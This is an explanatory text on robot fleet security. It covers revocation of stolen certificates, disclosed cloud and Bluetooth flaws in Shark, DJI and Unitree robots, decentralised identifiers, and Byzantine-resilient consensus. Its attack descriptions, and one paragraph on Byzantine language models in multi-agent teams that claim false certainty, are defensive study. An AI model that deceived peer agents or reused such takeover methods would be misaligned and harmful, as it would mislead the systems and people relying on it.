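When the operator sells robot 12, it should revoke the robot's fleet certificate and erase its keys, maps and Wi-Fi passwords. The manufacturer's cloud service also has to unlink the robot from the seller's account, or the seller may still be able to command it. Requiring the seller to approve the transfer makes a stolen robot harder to use, but it can leave a legitimate buyer with a useless machine if the seller has gone bankrupt.

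### Why an offline robot accepts a revoked certificate

Suppose an attacker copies robot 12's key at noon, and the operator finds out at 2 pm. The certificate authority cannot erase a certificate that other robots already accept, but it can add the certificate's number to a revocation list, which it signs, dates and sends to the fleet. A robot working in a basement without a connection still has the old list, so it accepts the stolen certificate, which has a genuine signature and has not expired.

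Let $R$ be the time left on the certificate when the theft happens, $D$ the time until the operator revokes it, and $L$ the oldest list a robot will rely on. If the thief cannot renew the certificate and the robots' clocks are right, they stop accepting it after at most

$$\min(R,\; D + L)$$

Suppose a stolen certificate has 200 days left. If revoking it takes two hours and robots reject revocation lists more than 24 hours old, the thief can use it for at most 26 hours. If robots accept a list of any age, an offline robot may accept the certificate for all 200 days.

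A strict limit on the list's age lets an attacker stop the fleet. If robots refuse all messages from one another once their list is a day old, an attacker can halt them by blocking new lists for a day. A robot with an old list could instead slow down and finish its current job but take no new orders from other robots.

Robots can also pass the list to one another. The authority's signature protects the list, so any robot can deliver it. A Byzantine robot can refuse to pass the list on, but it can't remove its own number.

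Another option is to issue certificates that last only a day, so that a stolen one soon expires even if no revocation list arrives. However, this makes the fleet more dependent on the certificate authority. If each robot renews its 24-hour certificate after 12 hours, the first certificates expire 12 hours into an outage at the authority, and all of them have expired after 24. Expiry also depends on the robot's clock, so a robot that gets its time from satellites may accept an expired certificate if an attacker sends it a false date.

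### A Shark certificate that worked on other vacuums

Shark's robot vacuums use certificates to log in to a message broker hosted by Amazon Web Services. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the intended design to a private inbox for each vacuum. The cloud rules were so broad that someone with one vacuum's certificate could also send commands to other vacuums.

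A researcher who goes by tokay0 took a robot vacuum apart and extracted its certificate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he tested the flaw only on vacuums he had bought. He used the certificate from one to take control of a different model and watch live pictures from its camera. The vacuums also stored Wi-Fi passwords unencrypted, along with maps of the home.

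To estimate how many vacuums the flaw might affect, tokay0 watched traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours. He saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices sent replies indicating that they supported remote commands. He did not take over any of these customers' vacuums. A reply shows only that a device has the command feature, not that it would accept commands sent with another vacuum's certificate, although CyberInsider describes the 673,816 as apparently vulnerable. tokay0 said the number of affected devices was difficult to estimate.

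The certificates worked only within their own region, so a breach in one region would not spread to the others, though each region was very large. Suppose each vacuum has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. In a region with 1.5 million vacuums, thieves would obtain about 150 keys a year. Those keys would expose about 150 homes if each opened only one vacuum, but if every key opened every vacuum in the region, the first theft would expose them all.

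The mistake may not have affected all of Shark's products. CyberInsider reports that another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, so the company may have introduced the fault later, when it changed how it set up new devices.

tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, acknowledged the report on 12 March and later promised a completion date by 10 July, which never came. tokay0 published on 13 July, and the company patched the flaw on 20 July, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. The repair therefore came 141 days after the private report but only seven days after publication. It took place entirely in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

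Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester, told Rogerson that this was a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud service correctly recognised the certificate but let its holder reach other vacuums. He also pointed out that several weaknesses had to combine: tokay0 could extract the key, the cloud accepted it too widely, and the vacuums ran the commands they received. A company that tests its robots and its cloud service separately could miss how serious the combination is.

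### One login and about 7,000 DJI vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and then wrote his own app. The app logged in with his vacuum's token, data that proves to the server that a user may access a device. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

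DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's message broker, which had no access rules for individual channels, so anyone who had logged in could read every device's messages. Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. From Barcelona, he found one vacuum by its serial number, saw that it was cleaning with its battery at 80%, and produced an accurate plan of the home. That vacuum belonged to a journalist at The Verge, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026).

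The figure of 7,000 counts reachable vacuums, not homes that someone spied on. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that the activity it found came mainly from researchers' tests and that it found no evidence of misuse.

DJI pointed out that it had encrypted the connections all along. The encryption kept outsiders from reading messages on their way to the broker, but the broker passed them to anyone who had logged in. Some of DJI's home batteries used the same broker and appeared on Azdoufal's screen, so a fault in the vacuum service also exposed a different product.

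DJI says it found the problem in late January 2026, before two outside researchers reported it, and it installed patches on 8 and 10 February. The first patch did not reach every server. A DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw was fixed, and about half an hour later Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him, according to Malwarebytes. At least one other flaw remained open on 17 February, DroneXL reported. DJI later said that its updates had fully resolved the original fault.

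The company also agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). The article also reports that the Romo had several security certifications, including one for the European standard ETSI EN 303 645. Such a certification evidently doesn't prove that the cloud service checks permissions properly. Testing whether one owner's login could access another owner's vacuum would have revealed the fault.

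### A Unitree robot that could attack the next one

The Unitree G1 EDU is a humanoid robot for research and teaching. On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme described how an attacker within Bluetooth range could take control of the computer that moves it. The robot accepted initial setup messages from any nearby device without the usual Bluetooth pairing step. A secret key protected the later steps, but Unitree's cloud service would give it to any logged-in user without checking whether the user's account owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The attack also relied on other flaws in the robot's software.

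A compromised G1 could then attack another within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this with two robots in one room, which shows that the attack can pass between robots but not how far or fast it would spread in practice. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) is concerned about warehouses and campuses where dozens of G1s might work close together.

An invented example shows why revocation needs to be fast. Suppose 40 such robots are all in range of one another, and each compromised robot takes over another every ten minutes. Starting from one compromised robot, the attacker would control four after 20 minutes and all 40 within an hour. A protocol designed for F = 3 would lose its guarantee after 20 minutes, and a revocation list that the operator sends out once a day would arrive too late.

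Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July. The Hacker News reports that this blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, but an attacker who already has a robot's key does not need to request it again. Keys that the service has already handed out therefore remain a risk until Unitree replaces them.

The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected and rates the severity as high, at 7.7 out of 10. Modern Robotics reports that version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September, blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this. He praised the company's cooperation, and Unitree paid him at least $5,000 for reporting the flaws.

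In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an earlier flaw of this kind in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it could also let one compromised robot take over others nearby without any action by a user.

### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics reports the first analysis of the database, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network without logging in or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with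 90% for flaws in AI software.

At least 40 of the flaws that attackers could exploit without a login have no confirmed fix, because only 127 flaws of any kind have one.

The percentages describe flaws rather than robots, so a flaw in a laboratory prototype counts as much as one shared by a million vacuums. Researchers also examine some products more closely than others. A flaw without a confirmed fix may have been repaired without an announcement. As with the G1, a flaw's status can remain uncertain when a manufacturer releases new firmware and nobody outside the company reports testing it.

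The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect people's physical safety, though it stresses that these are its own assessments and not proven attacks. Modern Robotics describes one plausible example, the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Shark and DJI required a valid login, but the Vision 60's control page did not, so anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, said no solution had been reported.

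### A delivery robot at another company's door

A certificate authority suits a fleet with one operator, but it is less convenient when a robot visits companies that have never dealt with its operator. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has published two standards that can help. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create without asking a central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name, for example that a robot has passed a safety test.

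Suppose a courier's robot wants to deliver a parcel inside an office building that belongs to another company.

1. The robot generates a key pair and creates an identifier, such as "did:example:robot42". It publishes a short DID document that contains its public key, for example on a shared ledger, a record that many computers keep jointly.
2. The courier signs a credential stating that this identifier belongs to one of its robots. An inspection company signs another, stating that the robot passed a safety test. The robot stores both.
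3. At the entrance, the building's door controller asks for proof of the operator and the safety test. It also sends a fresh random number.
4. The robot sends the two credentials and signs the random number with its private key. As in the ROS 2 handshake, the fresh number prevents replay.
5. The controller looks up the public keys of the robot, the courier and the inspector. It checks the signatures and expiry dates, and whether the courier or inspector has withdrawn a credential.
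6. The controller checks that the building's owner trusts this courier and this inspector. If so, it applies the building's own rules, which might allow the robot to use the lobby and one lift for 15 minutes.

*A Survey on Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2024) explains that the verifier does not have to contact the issuer directly. The door can therefore open even if the courier's servers are down, and the inspection company does not have to learn which buildings the robot visits.

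The robot can also present the same safety credential at a hospital or a warehouse without the owners having to create an account for it. If it needs a new key, it can usually update its DID document and keep its credentials, because they refer to the identifier instead of the key. Some identifiers consist of the public key itself, so a door can check them without looking anything up, but the robot can't change its key without changing its identifier.

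The last step failed at Shark and DJI. Decentralised identifiers would not stop the building's owner from making the same mistake by giving every robot with a valid credential access to every room.

### Robot prototypes

*RoboComm* (2025) uses these standards to let robots from different organisations buy and sell services. Each robot creates its own identifier and obtains credentials from designated issuers. The issuers sign each claim separately, so a robot can prove that it passed a safety test without revealing, say, its owner's address. Every claim must include the robot's identifier; otherwise, a robot could combine its own insurance with another robot's safety test. The robots exchange data directly because sending everything through a blockchain would be slower.

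Separate signatures make the credentials longer. With the signature sizes given earlier for drone radios, three elliptic-curve signatures add 192 bytes, which take about 6 milliseconds to send at 250 kilobits per second. Three of the shortest ML-DSA signatures, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, add 7,260 bytes and take 232 milliseconds. A robot can wait a quarter of a second at a door, but not before every position message. It would therefore make sense to check the credentials once and then protect later messages with short shared-key codes.

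The delivery scheme in *Customer Empowered Privacy-Preserving Secure Verification using Decentralized Identifier and Verifiable Credentials* (2022) gives the decentralised identifier to the customer instead of the robot. The government signs a credential with the customer's name and date of birth, and the customer decides which credentials to show the delivery company. The robot proves its identity with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences produce responses that are very hard to copy. The paper includes real-time experiments and a performance analysis.

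This type of circuit makes a robot's identity harder to copy, but someone still has to record the circuit's responses when the robot is known to be genuine. Whoever keeps that record has much the same role as a certificate authority at enrolment.

*Robonomics* (2019) describes another use for decentralised identifiers, in which a robot could attach a history to its identifier so that strangers can see how it has behaved. But the paper also describes the ability to create and discard many identifiers without a third party as fundamental to the approach. A robot with a bad history could then drop its identifier and start again with a new one. A history is useful only if a new identifier begins with little trust, or if an issuer limits how many identifiers each robot can have.

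### What a credential leaves open

Anyone can create an identifier, so the building's owner has to decide whose statements about it to believe. With 50 couriers and 200 buildings, every building assessing every courier would take 10,000 decisions. If they all rely on one inspection company, 250 relationships are enough, but that company then has almost the same power as a central certificate authority, even if the registry has no single owner. An attacker who steals the company's signing key can issue a safety credential to any machine.

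As with certificates, a thief who copies the robot's private key can answer the door's challenge just as the robot would. If that key also controls the DID document, the thief can replace the public key in it and lock the robot out of its own identity. The courier can prevent this lockout by using a separate key to change the document and storing that key away from the robot.

Issuers can withdraw a credential by publishing a status list, in which each credential has one bit that shows whether it is still valid. The W3C's format requires room for at least 131,072 credentials, so a verifier that downloads the list does not reveal which one it is checking. A list of that size takes only 16 kilobytes uncompressed. But a door that has been offline since yesterday still has yesterday's list, so it will accept a credential that the issuer withdrew this morning.

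Identifiers that anyone can create also make Sybil attacks easy, because a laptop can generate thousands of key pairs in seconds. If a group of robots averages one value per identifier, as in the five-robot example, an attacker can outnumber the honest robots without owning a single robot. The group can prevent this by counting only identifiers with a credential from a trusted issuer, provided the issuer checks each physical robot and gives it just one credential. Where no such issuer exists, robots need other evidence, such as whether messages from many identifiers come from one radio.

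A credential does not guarantee that a robot's messages are true either. The inspection company can confirm that the robot's brakes worked on the day of the test. If an attacker takes over the robot a week later, the robot can still show the same credential at the door and then report a false position to the lift.

### How connected cars limit their identities

Connected cars face a similar problem because they receive safety messages from cars they have not encountered before, including cars of other makes. They also have to protect their drivers' privacy. If a car always signed its messages with the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it across a city.

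In the US design, the Security Credential Management System, each car has a long-lived enrolment certificate that it does not show to other cars. It uses this certificate to obtain 20 temporary ones for each week and switches between them as it drives. Several organisations share the work of issuing them, so that no single organisation can link them to a particular car. Each certificate also lists the kinds of message its holder may send. An ambulance's certificate, for example, can allow it to request priority at traffic lights, which an ordinary car's does not.

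| | Fleet certificates | US vehicle certificates | DIDs with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for a machine | The operator's authority | Authorities that follow common rules | Any issuer the receiver trusts |
| Identities valid at once | Usually one | 20 | Unlimited |
| How others learn of a stolen key | Revocation list or expiry | Revocation list | Updated document or status list |

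The temporary certificates allow a Sybil attack. A compromised car with 20 valid certificates can pose as 20 cars, for instance to report a traffic jam that doesn't exist. This is a serious weakness, but the number of certificates limits how many cars it can pose as, whereas a robot can create as many decentralised identifiers as it likes.

Listing each of a car's certificates separately would make the revocation list very long, so the US design publishes a single value that lets other cars recognise all of the revoked car's remaining certificates. Before the value is published, other cars cannot tell that these certificates belong to the same car. Like the robot in the basement, a car that has not received the latest list still accepts revoked certificates.

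In the European system, the authority stops issuing temporary certificates to a compromised car, but it does not send cars a revocation list for those already issued. Because a car may store up to three months' supply, a compromised one can keep sending valid messages until its supply runs out. A smaller supply would shorten this period, but cars would then have to connect more often.

Delivery companies and building owners could borrow from these systems by agreeing on a few inspectors and allowing each robot only one valid credential at a time, which would expire after a day. The robots could still create their own identifiers, and new inspectors could join without replacing a central authority. An operator whose robots never leave its own warehouse would gain little from this, because it already decides which robots to trust. It would do better to check that its broker stops one robot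 from commanding another.

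## Averaging that ignores outliers

A robot with valid keys and permissions can still report a false altitude, and under the plain averaging rule one such robot can pull the whole fleet to any value. Resilient consensus limits this damage by letting the honest robots agree despite a bounded number of Byzantine ones, without having to identify the liars. In the best-known method, Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR), each robot ignores the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues worked out which networks W-MSR protects in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). Similar filters had existed for decades, but mostly for networks in which every member hears every other.

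### The W-MSR rule

Each robot has to know F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours it may have. In every round it takes four steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
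4. It replaces its value with a weighted mean of its own value and the values that remain.

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in K_i(t)} w_{ij}(t)\,x_j(t)$$

Here $K_i(t)$ contains robot $i$ and the neighbours whose values it kept. The weights add up to 1, and each must be at least some fixed positive number. A robot always keeps its own value, the only one it knows comes from an honest robot, whereas the older filters could discard it.

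In this example, the four honest robots hold 10, 12, 14 and 16, and a fifth always reports 100. Every robot hears all the others, F is 1 and the weights are equal.

| Robot's value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 100 and 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 100 and 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 100 and 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

In the second round, the robot at 13 moves to 13.75 and the others stay at 14. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size in each later round, so all four converge to 14. Under plain averaging, they would have ended at 100.

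The filter also works in this fleet when the faulty robot equivocates, meaning it sends different values to different robots. If the fifth robot reports 0 to the robots at 10 and 12, and 100 to those at 14 and 16, the first pair moves to 12 and the second to 14. The gap between the pairs then shrinks to a third of its previous size each round, and all four robots converge to 13. With plain averaging, the two pairs stayed 20 apart forever.

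### Networks that pass and networks that fail

The filter also discards honest values, which robots in a sparse network may need to reach agreement. Suppose four honest robots, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each hears only its two neighbors. A and B hold 10, C and D hold 16, and F is 1. A hears 10 from B and 16 from D, discards the 16 and stays at 10. The other three also discard the only value that differs from their own, so the two pairs never agree.

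If A and C are also linked, A hears 16 from both C and D but can discard only one of them, so it averages 10, 10 and 16 and moves to 12. C moves to 14 for the same reason. B and D move in later rounds, and all four converge to 13.

LeBlanc and colleagues describe the difference with a property they call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. The plain ring is not 2-robust because if A and B form one group and C and D the other, every robot has only one neighbour outside its group. With the extra link, the network is 2-robust. A group of one robot always meets this condition, because every robot has at least two neighbours. Otherwise, the groups are two pairs, and A has two neighbours outside its pair because it hears all the others.

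Knowing how many robots an attacker must remove to split a network is not enough to tell whether its robots will agree. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight robots form two groups of four, and each robot hears everyone in its own group and two robots in the other. An attacker would have to remove five robots to split this network. But with F = 2, each robot discards both values from the other group, so if the groups start at different values, they never agree, even with no attacker.

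Testing robustness by checking every pair of groups becomes impractical as the fleet grows. Four robots have 25 such pairs, and 20 robots have about 1.7 billion. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient test for arbitrary networks, but they found a simple way to build robust ones. An r-robust network stays r-robust when a new robot joins, as long as the new robot hears any r of the existing ones.

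For example, five fully connected robots form a 3-robust network with 10 links. A designer can add 95 more robots, linking each to three already in the network, and get a 3-robust fleet of 100 with 295 links. Linking every pair would take 4,950. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) addresses the related problem of getting the highest possible robustness from the fewest links.

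### How robust the network has to be

When the fleet has at most F attackers and each one broadcasts the same value to all its neighbours, the exact condition is a stricter property with two numbers. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s robots across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR works against F such attackers if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. The second number matters because if only F robots receive enough values from the other group to bring the two together, an attacker can choose to take over those F.

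The ring with the extra link is (2, 2)-robust, so it withstands one attacker that broadcasts the same value to all its neighbors, but not one that equivocates by sending them different values. Suppose A is Byzantine, B holds 10, C holds 13 and D holds 16. A keeps sending 10 to B and 16 to D. B discards C's value because it is the only one above its own, and D discards it because it is the only one below, so B stays at 10 and D stays at 16.

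W-MSR works against equivocation if and only if the network that remains after removing the Byzantine robots is (F+1)-robust. This holds whether F counts attackers in the whole fleet or in each neighbourhood. A designer can't check this condition in advance, because nobody knows which robots an attacker will take over.

The usual design rule for F attackers per neighbourhood is to make the whole network (2F+1)-robust. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that this is sufficient, and that (F+1)-robustness is necessary if the attackers broadcast. Between these two conditions, W-MSR works in some networks and fails in others, including at least one 2F-robust network for every F.

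The proof that (2F+1)-robustness suffices has two parts. The first shows that an honest robot's value never leaves the range of the honest values. A false value above every honest value is among the F highest that a robot receives, so the robot discards it. The robot likewise discards any false value below every honest value. The highest honest value therefore never rises, and the lowest never falls.

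The second part shows that the range shrinks to a point. Suppose instead that the highest and lowest honest values settled at two different levels.

1. Put the honest robots near the upper level in one group and those near the lower level in another.
2. By (2F+1)-robustness, a robot in one of the groups has at least 2F+1 neighbours outside its group. Say it is in the upper group.
3. At most F of those neighbours are Byzantine, so at least F+1 are honest and hold lower values.
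4. The robot discards at most F lower values, so it keeps at least one of the honest ones and moves down by at least a fixed share of the distance.
5. Repeating the argument removes honest robots from the groups until one group is empty. The highest or lowest honest value has then moved past the level where it was supposed to settle, which is a contradiction.

A fully connected fleet needs at least 4F+1 robots to pass this test. Splitting 4F robots into two groups of 2F leaves each robot with only 2F neighbours outside its group. Adding a robot to either group gives every member of the other group 2F+1 such neighbours.

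However, the test is stricter than W-MSR requires in a fully connected fleet, where the exact conditions give smaller numbers.

| Attackers | Condition on the network | Smallest fully connected fleet | For F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F in total, broadcasting | (F+1, F+1)-robust (exact) | 2F+1 | 3 |
| F in total or per neighbourhood, equivocating | Honest robots' own network is (F+1)-robust (exact) | 3F+1 | 4 |
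| F per neighbourhood, either kind | Whole network is (2F+1)-robust (sufficient) | 4F+1 | 5 |

Other algorithms need fewer links, but the robots must know the layout of the whole network and do much more computing. Pirani and colleagues describe W-MSR's stronger condition as a trade-off for an algorithm that is practical to run. Under that condition, W-MSR can tolerate F attackers in every neighbourhood, not just F in the whole fleet.

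### What the honest robots agree on

W-MSR guarantees that the honest robots' values converge to a single value and stay within the range of the honest starting values in every round. The values get ever closer but may never be exactly equal. If the network is not robust enough, they may not converge, but they still stay within that range as long as no robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours.

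The agreed value may differ from the honest robots' true average. In the five-robot example, the true average is 13, but the robots settle at 14 because three of them discard the honest 10 along with the lie. No resilient algorithm can guarantee the true average, according to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022).

An attacker who knows the rule can choose values that the robots won't discard. If the fifth robot always copies the highest honest value, the other four settle at about 14.2, and if it copies the lowest, they settle at about 11.8. In a fleet of three, the attacker can bring the two honest robots to any value between their starting values. For example, if they start at 10 and 16 and the attacker always reports 15, the robot at 10 discards the 16, the robot at 16 discards the 10, and each moves halfway towards 15 in every round. Three robots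 meet the exact condition for F = 1, but adding honest robots narrows the range of values the attacker can force.

In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, 14 robots started with values between 0 and 1, and the attacker controlled the one with the most neighbours. Under plain averaging, that robot pulled the others out of that range and kept them from agreeing. Under W-MSR, the others agreed on a value within the range, even when about half of the links failed at random in nine rounds out of ten, though agreement then took longer.

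Staying within the range keeps the robots safe only if every value in it is safe. Drones that start at safe altitudes between 10 and 16 metres can usually fly anywhere in between. But if one honest robot plans to pass a pillar on the left and another on the right, a compromise could send both into the pillar.

The filter also works only for values on which the robots are supposed to agree. In the earlier flock example, the phantom robot that held back the flock claimed to be 4 metres ahead of robot A. If A ignored that claim because no other neighbour was so close, it would also ignore a real robot in the same place.

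### When there are more liars than F

If two robots report 100 and F is still 1, each honest robot discards one false value and keeps the other. The four honest robots' values jump to between 30.4 and 35.5 in the first round and eventually reach 100. An attacker with one machine gets the same result by posing as two robots, which is called a Sybil attack.

An attacker can also exceed F by moving from robot to robot. Even if it controls only one robot at a time and the operator cleans each robot as soon as the attacker leaves, the cleaned robot may still hold the attacker's last value. Its neighbours can then receive two false values when they are set up to handle only one. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) shows that such an attacker can easily defeat the ordinary filter, and proposes modified versions that account for robots that are still recovering.

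Setting F higher protects against more liars, but each robot then discards more honest values and the network needs more links. *Competition-Based Resilience* proposes a rule that needs neither a value for F nor a robust network. Each robot keeps mixing its starting value back into the average. If the robots in the example give nine tenths of the weight to their starting values, the attacker who reports 100 raises the honest average only from 13 to 14.9. However, the honest robots never agree and end up spread between about 12.2 and 17.6. That spread may be acceptable for estimating a temperature, but it is too wide for choosing a meeting point.

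In *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that filters need many links and discard honest information. Their robots instead identify and cut off Byzantine neighbours and choose new ones, so a robot may need to listen to only one neighbour at a time. The method assumes no attack is under way at the start, and the network of possible neighbours must still be (F+1)-robust.

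*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this kind of filter to teams of language models. An earlier method for such teams relied on each model to report its own confidence, so a Byzantine model could claim to be certain. In the new method, each receiver calculates a confidence score for the answers it gets. The sender can't set this score directly, though a persuasive false answer might still get a high one.

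### Positions in two and three dimensions

W-MSR sorts single numbers, but positions have no natural order. The simplest solution is to filter each coordinate separately. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) explains that this only keeps the result inside a box around the honest positions. Suppose two honest robots propose meeting at (0, 0) and (10, 10), both on a diagonal street, and a third robot, the attacker, always reports (10, 0). As in the fleet of three above, the attacker controls each coordinate within the range of the honest values, so the honest robots agree to meet at (10, 0), a corner of the box 7 metres off the street.

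A stricter goal is to stay within the convex hull of the honest positions, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In this example, the hull is the stretch of street between the two robots. A robot can't identify the F neighbours that are lying, but it can try every way of leaving out F neighbours. At least one of these leaves only honest positions, so a point that lies in the hull of the remaining positions in every case must lie in the honest hull.

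Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2025), in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus With Constraints*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Each robot divides the positions it has into overlapping groups and finds a suitable point for each group by linear programming, a standard method for solving problems with many linear conditions. It then averages these points with its own position. In $n$ dimensions, the robot needs at least

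$$(n+1)F + 2$$

positions, including its own. With F = 1 that means five in the plane and six in space, and with F = 3 it means 11 and 14. The honest robots' own network also has to be $(nF+1)$-robust, so for one attacker in space it must be 4-robust, compared with 2-robust for a single number.

The method can also take a lot of computing time, because the number of groups can grow very quickly. By the paper's formula, a robot that uses 20 positions with F = 2 may have to process up to 11,628 groups per round in two dimensions and 50,388 in three. If it uses only eight positions in two dimensions, the minimum for F = 2, it has at most 21 groups to process but gets less information from its honest neighbours. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for low-dimensional problems such as choosing a meeting point.

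In a two-dimensional simulation, eight honest robots each received false positions from at most one Byzantine neighbour. The robots started in a square 4 units wide, and the false positions came from an area 8 by 10 units. The false positions misled the robots when they used plain averaging, but the robots came together when they used the new method.

### Limits that only some robots know

A meeting point may have to satisfy limits that no single robot knows in full. For example, one drone may know of a no-fly zone and another of a maximum distance from base. In Wang and colleagues' method, each robot combines its neighbours' positions as above, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies its own limits.

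The filter can cut off a robot with an important limit, even when no attacker is present. In one example, four honest robots are all connected to each other, but each may ignore one neighbour. If the first three ignore the fourth, they can agree on a point that violates its limit. The fourth can't join them without breaking that limit, so the fleet never agrees.

The remedy is redundancy in both the robots' connections and their knowledge of the limits. The network must always contain a large enough group of honest robots that influence one another and, directly or indirectly, all the rest. Together, the robots in any group of that size must also know all the limits. In a simulation with 30 robots and up to two Byzantine neighbours each, every robot knew two of the three limits, so any 11 robots together knew all three. The network included 15 fully connected robots, and each of the others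 received messages from at least six of them. All 30 reached the same permitted point, and the distance between them shrank exponentially.

A limit that only one robot knows about has no such protection. If the fleet obeyed every limit that a single robot reported, a Byzantine robot could invent a no-fly zone and keep the others out of it. Operators would do better to load important limits into every robot before departure.

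### Following a leader

W-MSR keeps the robots within their starting range, so it cannot raise drones hovering between 10 and 16 metres to 50 metres. In leader-follower control, the leaders broadcast a target, and the other robots filter what they hear and move towards the target.

A fleet needs several leaders if an attacker may compromise some of them. Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition called strong (2F+1)-robustness, which requires every group of followers to have a member with at least 2F+1 neighbours outside the group. For the group of all followers, this means that some follower must hear at least 2F+1 leaders. With F = 1, the fleet needs at least three leaders, all broadcasting the same target.

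Unlike ordinary robustness, this condition is quick to check. The check starts by marking all the leaders, then repeatedly marks every follower that hears from at least 2F+1 marked robots. The network passes if every robot ends up marked. A fleet with 17 followers needs at most 17 repetitions.

*Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (Yuan and Ishii, 2025) studies a leader whose target keeps changing. In its main case, the leader is trustworthy and its direct followers can identify it, so one leader is enough. The other followers depend on their neighbours, any of which may be Byzantine. Robots relay one another's values over several hops, which reduces the number of links this requires.

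Relaying lets a Byzantine robot alter every value that passes through it, so a follower can't just discard the F most extreme messages. It uses the path listed in each message to work out how many of the most extreme messages F robots could have sent or altered between them, and discards that many. Yuan and Ishii prove exactly which networks work with a given number of hops. At least 2F+1 followers must receive the leader's messages directly, however far the others relay them.

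In one simulation, two Byzantine robots sent false values to a network in which the leader's target kept changing. The followers failed to track the target without relaying, but when robots relayed messages over three hops, the followers started at values between 0 and 30 and stayed within 0.37 of the target after the first five seconds. The network had 33 links, some two-way, whereas an earlier method would have needed at least 55 one-way links.

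In a second simulation, followers were supposed to form a square around a moving leader in the plane, while one Byzantine robot reported different positions to different neighbours. Each robot subtracted its planned place in the formation from its position, so the results would all match when the formation was correct. The followers split into two groups without relaying, but when messages were relayed over two hops they formed the square, with errors of at most 0.41 in one direction and 0.49 in the other after five seconds.

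The proofs guarantee much less accuracy than these simulations achieved. With the simulations' tolerance of 0.1, the general bound on the error is 0.1 for one honest follower and 15.3 for five, because it includes a sum of factorials. Yuan and Ishii call the bound conservative and give a tighter one for fleets in which many followers hear the leader directly.

Relaying also requires a stricter assumption about attackers, since F must now bound the number of Byzantine robots within the relay distance. In the ring of twelve robots described earlier, where every third robot is Byzantine, each honest robot has one Byzantine neighbour but two Byzantine robots within two hops. Each robot must also know the network layout within the relay distance. The analysis assumes that Byzantine robots can alter relayed values but not the listed paths, though Yuan and Ishii say that false paths are easy to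 detect.

### Robots that must keep their network robust

A network of moving robots may stop being robust for a while. For W-MSR without leaders, LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the network doesn't have to be robust in every round, as long as it becomes robust again within some fixed number of rounds. Liao and colleagues list variants of the filter for other practical conditions, including one in which robots send values only after certain events and another for robots whose commands set their acceleration.

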